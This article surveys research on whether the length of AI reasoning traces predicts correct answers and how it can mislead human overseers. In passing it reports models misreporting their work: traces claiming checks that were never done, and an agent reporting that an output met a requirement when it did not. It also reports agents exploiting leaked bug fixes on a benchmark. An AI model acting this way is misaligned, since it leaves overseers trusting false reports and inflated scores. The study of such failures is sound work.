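# Reasoning length as a misleading cue of reliability for human overseers

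## What reasoning length is and how a human overseer sees it

Reasoning length is the amount of text an AI language model generates while working on a problem, before its final answer. Nearly all leading AI systems of 2026 produce such text, from a few lines to many pages. Users usually see some sign of its length, such as the text itself, a label like "thought for 40 seconds", or a long pause. An *overseer*, anyone who has to decide whether to accept, check or reject an AI system's output, may well treat that sign as evidence about whether the answer is right. People judge each other's work this way too. An accountant who spends a day on a tax return seems more likely to get it right than one who spends ten minutes.

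Whether the habit carries over to AI depends on three things that are easy to confuse: whether more reasoning causes better answers, whether long reasoning predicts a right answer, and whether people believe that it does. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, hospital treatment saves lives, even though patients who stay for weeks die more often than patients who go home the same day.

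### Where the length comes from

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. An ordinary model starts on the answer straight away, while a *reasoning model* first generates working text called a *reasoning trace*. Every later token depends on the trace as well as the question, so the model can use intermediate results from the trace when it generates the answer.

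*Thinking*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives a short example of a model finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The displayed reasoning consists of three divisions with remainder (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0) and the result, 21. The reply to the user begins after that.

Traces on harder problems are longer and much less tidy. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, studied DeepSeek-R1, a model whose traces anyone can read. They found that the traces follow a regular pattern: a statement of the goal, a breakdown of the problem that leads to a first solution, and then one or more reconsiderations of the earlier reasoning, often introduced by "wait" or "alternatively". This pattern comes from training, in which the developers had the model attempt problems and rewarded attempts that ended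 in correct answers. They rewarded an early version of R1 only for accuracy and format, yet its average response grew longer as training went on.

*Reasoning length*, counted in tokens, depends partly on the question. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, with fewer on simple tasks. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 160 short puzzles to 120 people and seven reasoning models. Each puzzle asked which of two explanations better connects the beginning and end of a story. The models also wrote longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55 after adjusting for the length of the puzzle text. Trace length therefore partly reflects difficulty, but even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a third of the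 variation.

Some of the remaining variation in length has little to do with how hard a question is. R1's responses to factual questions averaged about 200 tokens when Marjanović and colleagues supplied a correct passage with the question, and about 1,300 when the passage was irrelevant. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data.

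The choice of model matters at least as much. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two models on the same lottery problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Both solved it correctly by a similar method, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. An overseer who switches models therefore has no reason to judge "long" by the same standard.

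A *reasoning budget* is a setting that guides or limits how long a model reasons. Some budgets are effort levels such as "low" and "high", which Anthropic describes as soft guidance. Others are hard caps on the number of tokens. Neither kind determines exactly how long the model reasons. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at a medium setting used between 7% and 20% of the tokens they had available. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in one test, raising an output cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased average use by 2.9 tokens. Effort labels also aren't comparable between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared "light thinking" settings from several providers and found that average reasoning length differed by two orders of magnitude.

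Finally, reasoning length depends on chance. The model draws each token at random from its probabilities, so two runs on the same question can diverge early and end at very different lengths. Chen and colleagues gave three models each of 60 AIME problems six times. The longest run used on average 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and at most 9.7 times as many.

### What reaches the overseer

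Few overseers see a token count. Depending on the product, they instead get one or more of four indirect signs of reasoning length: the raw trace, a *reasoning summary* (a shorter text shown in place of the trace), a displayed thinking time, and the *response time* (the wait from the request to the answer). Engineers also track the *time to first token*, the wait until the first word appears.

These measures can easily diverge. Suppose a model generates 100 tokens per second, and a product shows an 80-word summary however long the trace is. Its label counts only the seconds the model spends generating the trace, not the answer.

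| Situation | Trace | Summary | Label | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, quiet server | 3,000 tokens | 80 words | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Same question, 30 seconds in a queue | 3,000 tokens | 80 words | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Same question, chips three times as fast | 3,000 tokens | 80 words | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Easier question, quiet server | 1,000 tokens | 80 words | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

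A busy server doubles the wait but doesn't change the trace. The last two rows look identical to the overseer, although one trace is three times as long as the other.

The numbers in the table are invented, but such gaps do occur. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran AIME problems through Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort and compared the visible replies with the number of tokens billed. On two problems from the 2025 contest, the model produced about 10 tokens each, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. On two from 2026, the visible replies were just as short, but the model used 755 and 1,627 billed tokens.

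Developers can also shorten the wait without changing the reasoning. Anthropic notes that leaving out the reasoning summary lets the answer start sooner, though the customer still pays for the full trace. OpenAI suggests having the model write a short preamble before the deeper reasoning, so that the first visible word arrives early.

An overseer can still infer from a long wait that the model probably did some reasoning, but the wait is weaker evidence of how much. On the hardest problems of one mathematics benchmark, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models took up to ten times as long per question as models without a reasoning stage, a difference large enough for an overseer to notice.

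An overseer who reads the raw trace can see how much text the model generated, but that text is only an imperfect record of the computation that produced the answer. Hu and colleagues review experiments in which models reached correct answers after invalid reasoning, and others in which a hint changed the answer without appearing anywhere in the trace.

### Three ways to compare long with short

To learn what extra reasoning does, an experimenter can run the same model on the same questions at a low and a high reasoning budget. Because the experimenter sets the budget, a difference in accuracy counts as an effect of that setting. Moon ran this comparison with GPT-5.4-mini on five AIME problems. The model got four of the five right at each setting, and the average call cost four times as much at high effort. Five problems are far too few to tell whether the extra reasoning affects accuracy.

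Most overseers never see that comparison. Someone who sends a chatbot twenty queries in a day tends to leave the setting alone and gets twenty traces for twenty different questions. Length then varies with difficulty, as Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, and a long trace may mainly indicate a hard question. Comparisons across different questions often show longer traces for wrong answers, though *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) finds the relation flat in some models. Marjanović and colleagues, who found the same pattern in R1, warn against taking it as evidence that models should get less room to reason.

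Comparing repeated attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant. Reasoning models change their final answers between attempts, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports from a graduate economics exam, so one question can yield both right and wrong attempts to compare. Su and colleagues drew ten attempts per question from two small models and ranked the attempts by length. Marjanović and colleagues drew fifty for each of 30 AIME problems and sorted the attempts into five groups by length.

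Su and colleagues describe this design as holding all other factors constant, which seems too strong. A mistake early in a trace can both lengthen it and make the answer wrong, in which case the length didn't cause the error. Repeated attempts do show whether an overseer who regenerates an answer several times should prefer the shorter or the longer versions.

### Calibration, discrimination and reliance

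An overseer's judgment can go wrong in two ways, and researchers have a measure for each. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used both measures in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts *N* judgments into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

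$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of judgments in bin *m*. Say an overseer rates five answers at 90% and five at 60%, and three in each group are correct. The gap is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. A perfect score is zero, and because the formula takes absolute values, too little confidence raises the error just as too much does.

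*Discrimination* is how well a signal or a person separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Its measure, AUROC (some papers write AUC), is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}} I(s_i > s_j)$$

Here $N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their scores, and $I$ equals 1 when the correct answer scores higher, 0 when it scores lower, and, by the usual convention, one half when the two tie. If an overseer rates two correct answers at 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones at 0.7 and 0.5, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

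The score can also be reasoning length instead of a person's confidence. Suppose the two correct answers have traces of 400 and 900 tokens and the two incorrect ones have traces of 700 and 2,000. The correct answer has the longer trace in only one of the four pairings, so scoring longer traces higher gives an AUROC of 0.25. A value that far below 0.5 means that length does predict correctness, but it is the shorter traces that tend to be correct. Someone who favoured the shorter trace would score 0.75.

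Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 60% of answers are right and an overseer rates every answer at 60%, the calibration error is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the ratings don't help the overseer choose which answers to check.

Both measures concern *trust*, which is what a person says about an answer. *Reliance* is acting on it. Steyvers and colleagues recorded the two separately in their multiple-choice experiments. Participants first gave a probability that the model was right, then chose their own answer with the model's help. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence, calibration and discrimination improved, but the answers people chose were no more accurate. Most participants knew too little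 about the subjects to do better alone. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model scored 39%. A person can doubt an answer and still use it because they have no better one, so confidence ratings alone may not show whether people will rely on an answer.

### What would make length misleading

Reasoning length is a misleading cue if it shifts people's confidence in the wrong direction, or by the wrong amount, given how length relates to correctness. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time after short traces and 70% after long ones. An overseer who is more confident after long traces has the direction wrong. If the model is instead right 70% of the time after short traces and 75% after long ones, an overseer whose confidence rises from 70% to 90% has the direction right, but the increase is 20 points when only 5 would be justified.

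Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations accompanying an answer raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This makes a similar error about reasoning traces plausible but doesn't establish it, because a trace differs from an explanation written for the reader.

Showing that error requires measuring both how length relates to correctness and how people respond to length, using the same signal and the same comparison. Evidence that a higher budget improves accuracy cannot justify extra confidence in the longest of five attempts at one question. Token counts alone cannot justify confidence in a slow reply either, because the delay may have come from a queue. If the overseer already knows that a question is hard, a long trace that only reflects its difficulty adds little information, and lowering confidence for both would count the same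 fact twice.

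## Recorded outputs: are longer traces more often wrong?

On tests of mathematics and science, wrong answers tend to follow longer traces than right ones, both across different questions and among repeated attempts at the same question. The size of the gap varies a lot between models, and on one quite different task, wrong answers follow slightly shorter traces.

In these studies, researchers let models reason for as long as they would, up to some cap, then sorted the recorded outputs by length and counted the errors. The results can show whether longer traces are more often wrong, but not whether the length causes the errors.

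### Different questions

Su and colleagues compared the lengths of two small models' right and wrong answers across different questions. On MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students, one model averaged 2,460 tokens when right and 6,106 when wrong, and the other averaged 2,907 and 6,521. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, one model's wrong answers were more than twice as long as its right ones (3,069 tokens against 1,375), but the other's were only about a quarter longer (842 against 667). Marjanović and colleagues also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in R1, a model several hundred times larger.

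The pattern persists in much stronger models. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports token counts for several of them on mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct runs | Incorrect runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 30,100 | 40,300 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16,300 | 23,100 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43,800 | 82,400 | 1.9 |
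| GPT 5.6 Sol Max | 18,400 | 39,900 | 2.2 |

An overseer would struggle to notice a ratio of 1.3 without seeing the token count. Comparing raw lengths across models can also mislead here, because a typical wrong run from GPT 5.6 Sol Max is shorter than a typical right run from Claude Opus 4.6.

### From the shortest traces to the longest

Averages don't show at what length accuracy drops. The best source for that is *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, in which four models each made three attempts at 150 problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. The researchers sorted each model's 450 answers by length into ten equal groups. The groups mix answers to different questions with repeated attempts at the same question, but each question contributes only three answers per model, so the differences between groups probably mostly reflect different questions. The table gives the accuracy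 in each group, with the average length in words in brackets.

| Tenth | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80.0% (141) | 84.4% (188) | 84.4% (538) | 93.3% (483) |
| 2 | 91.1% (192) | 71.1% (298) | 84.4% (709) | 100.0% (652) |
| 3 | 93.3% (246) | 91.1% (599) | 80.0% (835) | 88.9% (1,013) |
| 4 | 93.3% (322) | 84.4% (810) | 93.3% (972) | 77.8% (1,674) |
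| 5 | 84.4% (403) | 86.7% (1,006) | 80.0% (1,173) | 75.6% (2,043) |
| 6 | 84.4% (534) | 68.9% (1,265) | 73.3% (1,467) | 75.6% (2,412) |
| 7 | 84.4% (758) | 73.3% (1,570) | 75.6% (1,877) | 71.1% (2,901) |
| 8 | 80.0% (1,359) | 75.6% (2,146) | 66.7% (2,579) | 75.6% (3,887) |
| 9 | 62.2% (2,580) | 51.1% (3,147) | 66.7% (3,613) | 68.9% (4,961) |
| 10 (longest) | 44.4% (4,525) | 24.4% (4,727) | 73.3% (7,074) | 84.4% (8,898) |

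R1's accuracy peaks at 93.3% in the third and fourth tenths of traces by length and falls to 44.4% in the longest tenth. R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, falls to 24.4% in its longest tenth. QwQ-32B's accuracy declines much less, and it isn't lowest in the longest tenth.

The paper describes Qwen3's accuracy as essentially flat. That fits the first and last tenths, at 93.3% and 84.4%, but accuracy falls from 100% in the second tenth to 68.9% in the ninth before recovering. Each tenth holds only 45 answers, so the recovery is seven more right answers. R1's drop from 42 right answers out of 45 to 20 is much harder to explain by chance.

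Whether a given length is a bad sign therefore depends on the model. A trace of about 2,500 words is in the second-longest tenth of R1's traces, where 62% of answers are right. For Qwen3, that length is near the median, where 76% are right. The paper interprets unusually long traces from R1 as a sign of difficulty with the problem, and long traces from QwQ and Qwen3 as those models' usual style.

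For R1, the researchers also checked whether the pattern holds within each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. When they kept only the answers no longer than the median for their level, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.6%. This implies that the longer half were right only about 72% of the time.

### Traces that hit the cap

Token caps may also explain the contrast between R1 and Qwen3. A trace that reaches the researchers' cap often stops before the model has given an answer, and the grader marks it wrong. Such traces are also among the longest in the data, so a low cap can inflate the link between length and error.

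*How Much Thinking is Enough?* states a cap of 8,192 tokens. Mathematical text usually takes well over one token per word, so R1's longest tenth, at 4,525 words on average, may have come close to the cap. Qwen3's longest tenth averaged 8,898 words, which can't fit into 8,192 tokens. Apparently the cap didn't limit Qwen3, and it may not have limited QwQ either. If so, R1 may look worse partly because it had less room to finish. Su and colleagues' results have a similar weakness. Their cap was about 8,000 tokens, so wrong answers that average more than 6,000 tokens probably include many that reached it.

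In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models had to count items, sometimes more than they could count reliably. In those harder cases, the median trace was about 2,100 tokens when the count was right and 2,700 when it was wrong. When the model returned no number, the median was about 6,400 tokens, and nearly all of those traces had reached the cap. Treating missing answers as wrong would make the 600-token gap look much larger.

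A higher token limit nearly eliminates cut-off answers on some benchmarks but not on all. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave eight models up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Fewer than 1% of each model's attempts reached that limit on MATH-500, but between 8% and 11% of the reasoning models' attempts did on the harder AIME problems. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, gave no answer in 7.8% of its AIME attempts. These made up more than a quarter of its AIME errors. Length still predicted errors well on MATH-500, where few attempts reached the limit, so cut-off traces can't account for the whole link between length and error.

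### Repeated attempts at the same question

Comparing repeated attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. Su and colleagues ranked their ten attempts per question by length in four combinations of model and benchmark. The shortest attempts were the most accurate in one combination, the second shortest in two, and the fourth shortest in the other. Accuracy declined as attempts got longer than that. In every combination, the shortest attempt was right on more than 60% of questions. Su and colleagues conclude that an attempt can be too short as well as too long, but the most accurate attempts were always among the five shortest.

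An appendix to *ShorterBetter* (2025) measures the difference in tokens between right and wrong attempts. The researchers had two small models trained on R1's outputs attempt each of 150 problems from five mathematics benchmarks ten times. They then dropped every problem that a model always got right or always got wrong, since it allowed no comparison. On the rest, wrong attempts were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right attempts at the same problem for one model, and 5,910 for the other. A minority of very long traces could account for much of that average difference.

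Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, dealt with runaway traces by leaving out any that didn't finish within 32,768 tokens. They had four models answer every question 20 times. The questions came from three school and student mathematics contests with 30 problems each, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each question they compared the attempt with the shortest trace, the one with the longest, and one picked at random. Average accuracy on the three contests was as follows:

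| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

On GPQA-Diamond the shortest attempts beat the longest by 8 to 13 points.

Across the four models and four benchmarks, the longest attempt did worst in all sixteen combinations. The shortest attempt's advantage was less consistent, since a random attempt beat it in four combinations by up to 5.6 points, though one problem is worth 3.3 points on a 30-problem contest. An overseer with several attempts to compare therefore has better reason to distrust the longest than to trust the shortest.

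Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method called short-m@k. The system starts *k* attempts at a question in parallel and stops all of them as soon as *m* have finished reasoning. It then takes the majority answer among those *m*, breaking ties in favour of the shortest trace. If five attempts run with *m* = 3 and the first three to finish give 12, 15 and 12, the system stops the other two and answers 12.

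They compared the method with an ordinary majority vote, which waits for every attempt. With *m* = 1, the system takes the first attempt to finish. For one model, this matched the majority vote with up to 40% fewer reasoning tokens. But as the number of attempts grew, the majority vote did better in three of the four models. With *m* = 3, the method beat the majority vote at every compute budget and was up to 33% faster.

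The rule applies only to traces on the same question. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions need longer reasoning, so a trace's shortness is no reason to trust it over a longer trace on a different question.

### A task where longer traces did slightly better

Nearly all the results so far come from questions with a single short answer. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a model instead reads the text of an academic paper and draws up the paper's causal diagram, a list of factors and of arrows showing which factor influences which. The average diagram has 25 factors and 37 arrows. Another AI model grades the answer with an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's entries that are right with the share of the true entries it includes. A perfect score is 1.

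The researchers sorted each model's traces into quarters by length. Each of the 292 papers is a separate task, so this again compares different questions. Most models did slightly better with longer traces. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 in the shortest quarter and 0.58 in the longest.

The evidence for a real trend is weak. Claude's correlation between length and score was 0.096, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Only Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 had significant correlations (0.168 and 0.163), each accounting for less than 3% of the variation in scores. The paper concludes that length doesn't reliably predict performance on this task.

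Still, the result differs clearly from the mathematics benchmarks, where the longest traces were often much worse. One possible reason is that longer papers tended to state their causal claims more explicitly, which made the diagrams easier to draw. If longer papers also led to longer traces, trace length and diagram quality would rise together. Another possible reason is that a diagram with dozens of entries takes a lot of reasoning, and a short trace may mean that the model skipped some of them. Either way, an overseer shouldn't assume that a rule learned from contest problems holds for long, open-ended work.

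### What fills the longer traces

Traces of equal length can contain different kinds of reasoning. For models with readable traces, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* sorted each passage into one of six types, such as planning, checking and backtracking. Correct responses spent a larger share of their tokens on planning and verification, and incorrect ones spent more on exploration. Models also switched strategy more often on harder problems. Hassid and colleagues found that shorter traces backtracked less, and that fewer backtracks were associated with better results even among traces of similar length.

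Some of the extra text adds nothing to the reasoning. In the causal-diagram study, researchers read some of QwQ's longest traces and found the model repeatedly making small changes to its formatting.

The counting study has more troubling examples, because the traces look careful. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* examined 697 traces with wrong final counts. In 434 (62%), the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces described the task but included no arithmetic, some contradicted their own answer, and others confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began. One model gave a wrong answer when counting 37 items, far fewer than it could usually handle. Its trace mentioned "multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count" but showed no counting.

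These traces can mislead an overseer who takes length as a sign of care, because each statement that the work has been checked makes the trace longer, whether or not the model checked it.

### Length as an error detector

If long traces are more often wrong, an overseer could use length to decide which answers to check. AUROC measures how well this works. In the figures below, a score above 0.5 means that shorter traces are more likely to be right.

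Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested the idea on ten question datasets, mostly about general, medical and scientific knowledge. For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.616 to 0.810 across datasets and averaged 0.728.

Devic and colleagues compared length with the model's stated confidence, which researchers get by asking the model how sure it is. On average, length scored within two or three points of stated confidence on a 100-point scale. The two signals also complement each other. When the researchers put both on a common scale and added them, the sum was the best of the three measures in 110 of 120 tests on their larger models. Length is easier to get in practice because it doesn't require changing the prompt.

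They then checked two ways in which the result could be an artefact:

- **Difficulty.** The researchers took 10,000 mathematics questions that another model had rated for difficulty. Length did better than guessing within each level, so it carries some information beyond how hard a question is.
- **Training.** A common training algorithm, GRPO, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which gives models an incentive to be long-winded when they are wrong. Devic and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO and again with a version that drops this division. The average AUROC of length was 0.585 with the original and 0.591 with the corrected version, up from 0.558 before training. The quirk therefore doesn't seem to explain the signal, though the signal in this small model was weak in either case.

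The main limitations are that all the models tested derive from one family, Qwen, and that length was less informative on questions the models mostly got wrong.

Althoubi found a much stronger signal on MATH-500. Eight models each answered every problem eight times, and the AUROC of length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest value. The average was almost the same for models that used a reasoning stage (0.872) and models that didn't (0.878).

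This contradicts Devic and colleagues, who had concluded that length becomes informative only after a model has been trained to reason. Althoubi had also predicted, in writing and in advance, that the signal would be stronger in reasoning models. Althoubi attributes the result to the format of the answer. When a model has to work out an answer to a mathematics problem, the length of its response varies widely and rises with difficulty, but it varies much less on multiple-choice questions. Across the eight models, the AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice, where 0.5 is chance level.

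Counting words that signal doubt, such as "maybe" or "wait", predicts wrong answers about as well as trace length does, according to Devic and colleagues. Althoubi's data suggest that this works because longer traces contain more of these words, so an overseer who counts them may just be measuring length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, but after a statistical correction for length this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

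### From a ranking to a decision

A good AUROC shows that length can rank a batch of answers by how likely they are to be wrong. But an overseer usually has to judge one answer at a time, and the evidence that length helps with this is less encouraging.

*U-Space* (2026) compares right and wrong answers from three models on four benchmarks. The median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. *U-Space* treats length as useful in the aggregate but insufficient for judging a single answer. Even among the longest tenth of R1's traces on MATH-500, 44% of the answers were right.

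Length also didn't help when Althoubi used it to weight votes. Althoubi took a vote among eight attempts at each question, giving more weight to attempts that scored better on one of six confidence signals, including length. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain majority vote, mainly because the weighted vote picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. Althoubi tested only weighting, so this result doesn't conflict with the success of short-m@k, which drops the longer attempts altogether.

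Trace length is also a weaker signal on unfamiliar material. In all eight models, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on four other benchmarks taken together than on MATH-500. In six of them, length lost more than any other signal. The abstract of *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different measure of uncertainty, also describes trace length as inconsistent across models.

Even with that loss subtracted from its MATH-500 score, every model still scores between 0.71 and 0.78, well above guessing. Two of the four other benchmarks are multiple choice, where length is a weaker signal to begin with. On AMC, another American school mathematics contest, length reached 0.965 for one model, higher than any score on MATH-500. A rule learned on one kind of question seems to transfer badly to another kind.

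Length cutoffs transfer even worse between problem sets, because typical lengths differ so much. Qwen3-8B averaged 5,251 tokens per answer on MATH-500. An overseer used to these problems might reasonably decide to double-check anything above 10,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the same model averaged 16,058 tokens, so the rule would flag a typical answer even though the model was right 72% of the time.

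## Experiments that change how long a model reasons

Recorded outputs can't show whether long reasoning causes wrong answers or merely accompanies hard questions and early mistakes. Stopping the model sooner would help only if the extra reasoning itself causes the wrong answers.

To find out, researchers have to intervene by raising or lowering the reasoning budget, cutting a trace off partway, editing its text, or changing the training that taught the model to produce it.

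### More effort usually helps

The simplest experiment is to run one model on the same questions at several effort settings. In results from 2026, higher settings usually improve the answers, though not for every model.

*CaveBench* (2026) has 200 questions about physical events, and an answer counts only if it gets a whole sequence of six events right. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes logic problems about which things are in front of or behind others. *Argo-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents the kind of data tasks that arise in large companies. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100. The logic scores are for the largest problems, and a dash means there is no score for that setting.

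| Test | Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event sequences | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5 | 67.0 | 74.0 | – |
| Event sequences | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 21.5 | 8.0 | – |
| Front-and-behind logic | GPT-5.4 | 64.5 | 85.0 | 94.0 | – |
| Company data | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Company data | Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Company data | Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

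GPT-6.1 Sol improved on event sequences as its reasoning grew sevenfold, from 472 to 3,287 tokens per question. The GPT-6 and Claude models also improved with each increase in effort on *Argo-Bench*, where going from high to extra-high effort added 1.9 to 11.5 points.

Gemini's score on event sequences fell from 21.5 to 8, while its average reasoning grew by only 9%, from about 5,280 tokens to 5,770. The extra text seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, and the setting may have changed something else about how the model works. Qwen's score may have dipped because it has a smaller context window than the other models. All 65 runs on *Argo-Bench* that exceeded the context limit were Qwen's.

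Sometimes most of the benefit appears only near the highest effort settings. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus predicted ranges of values on 38 physics tasks. High effort cut its error score to about a third of the score at the default setting, and extra-high effort cut it to about a twenty-eighth. Between those two settings, the model's median output grew from 5,100 to 47,000 tokens.

Extra reasoning effort improves results little when a model already scores close to the maximum. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests how well models identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. GPT-5.5 went from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at extra-high, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano went from 77.0% to 84.3%.

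Longer reasoning also achieves little when the model lacks something that reasoning can't supply. On the visual puzzles of *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra-high effort increased accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per question. The paper attributes this to the models failing to extract the right evidence from the image, so that they reason at length from bad information.

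### Gains and losses on single tasks

At a higher effort setting, a model can fail questions it solved at a lower one, even when its overall score improves. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort settings for eight models on four benchmarks. When a model called Inkling went from low to medium effort, it solved 21 science questions it had missed before and missed 5 it had solved, a net gain of 16. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5 and lost 8 when it went from high to extra-high effort.

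Most of these losses may be luck. The researchers ran the terminal tasks only once per setting, and when they ran another benchmark four times, such reversals appeared about as often as chance would produce. So the losses don't establish that more effort made any particular task harder. Still, someone who gets a wrong answer at high effort might have got a right one at low effort.

Extra effort is often unnecessary. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. A user who pays for high effort and gets a right answer can't see whether the effort was needed. Economists call this kind of product a *credence good*. A patient who recovers after an expensive treatment likewise can't see what would have happened without it. Sun and colleagues got better value by starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after the answer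 failed a check. This did at least as well as always using the top setting, but it requires a reliable check.

For agents, which act over many steps, effort also changes what the model does. One software benchmark accidentally left each bug's official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort therefore came from looking up the fix more often.

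Agents at higher effort also check their work more, whether or not the checks help. Between Claude Sonnet 5's lowest and highest settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on terminal tasks that it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on those that it failed at both. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported in its highest-effort run that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the external test, which the low-effort run had passed.

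### Tasks where more reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to find tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They built three main kinds:

- **Counting with distractions.** The prompt says, for example, that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2.
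- **Prediction with misleading details.** The model predicts a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours are by far the best guide.
- **Logic grids.** The model works out who has which property from a list of clues, much as in a Sudoku made of words.

The researchers tested each task in two ways. In the *controlled* version, they used token budgets or effort levels to ask the model for more or less reasoning. In the *natural* version, they let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. Only the controlled version is an experiment on length, since the natural version compares repeated attempts.

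On the counting questions with irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the requested reasoning length increased. With irrelevant code, its accuracy fell to about 80%, whereas the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 improved. In the reasoning traces, models identify the simple answer, then go back to the distracting material and try to use it.

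DeepSeek-R1's results show why natural and requested reasoning lengths need separate treatment. With five distractions in the prompt, its accuracy dropped from 70% on the shortest of the five natural attempts to 30% on the longest. Accuracy did not drop this way when the researchers requested longer reasoning. This suggests that R1's long attempts were mostly a result of difficulty with the problem rather than a cause of errors, although the requested budgets changed the actual length only modestly.

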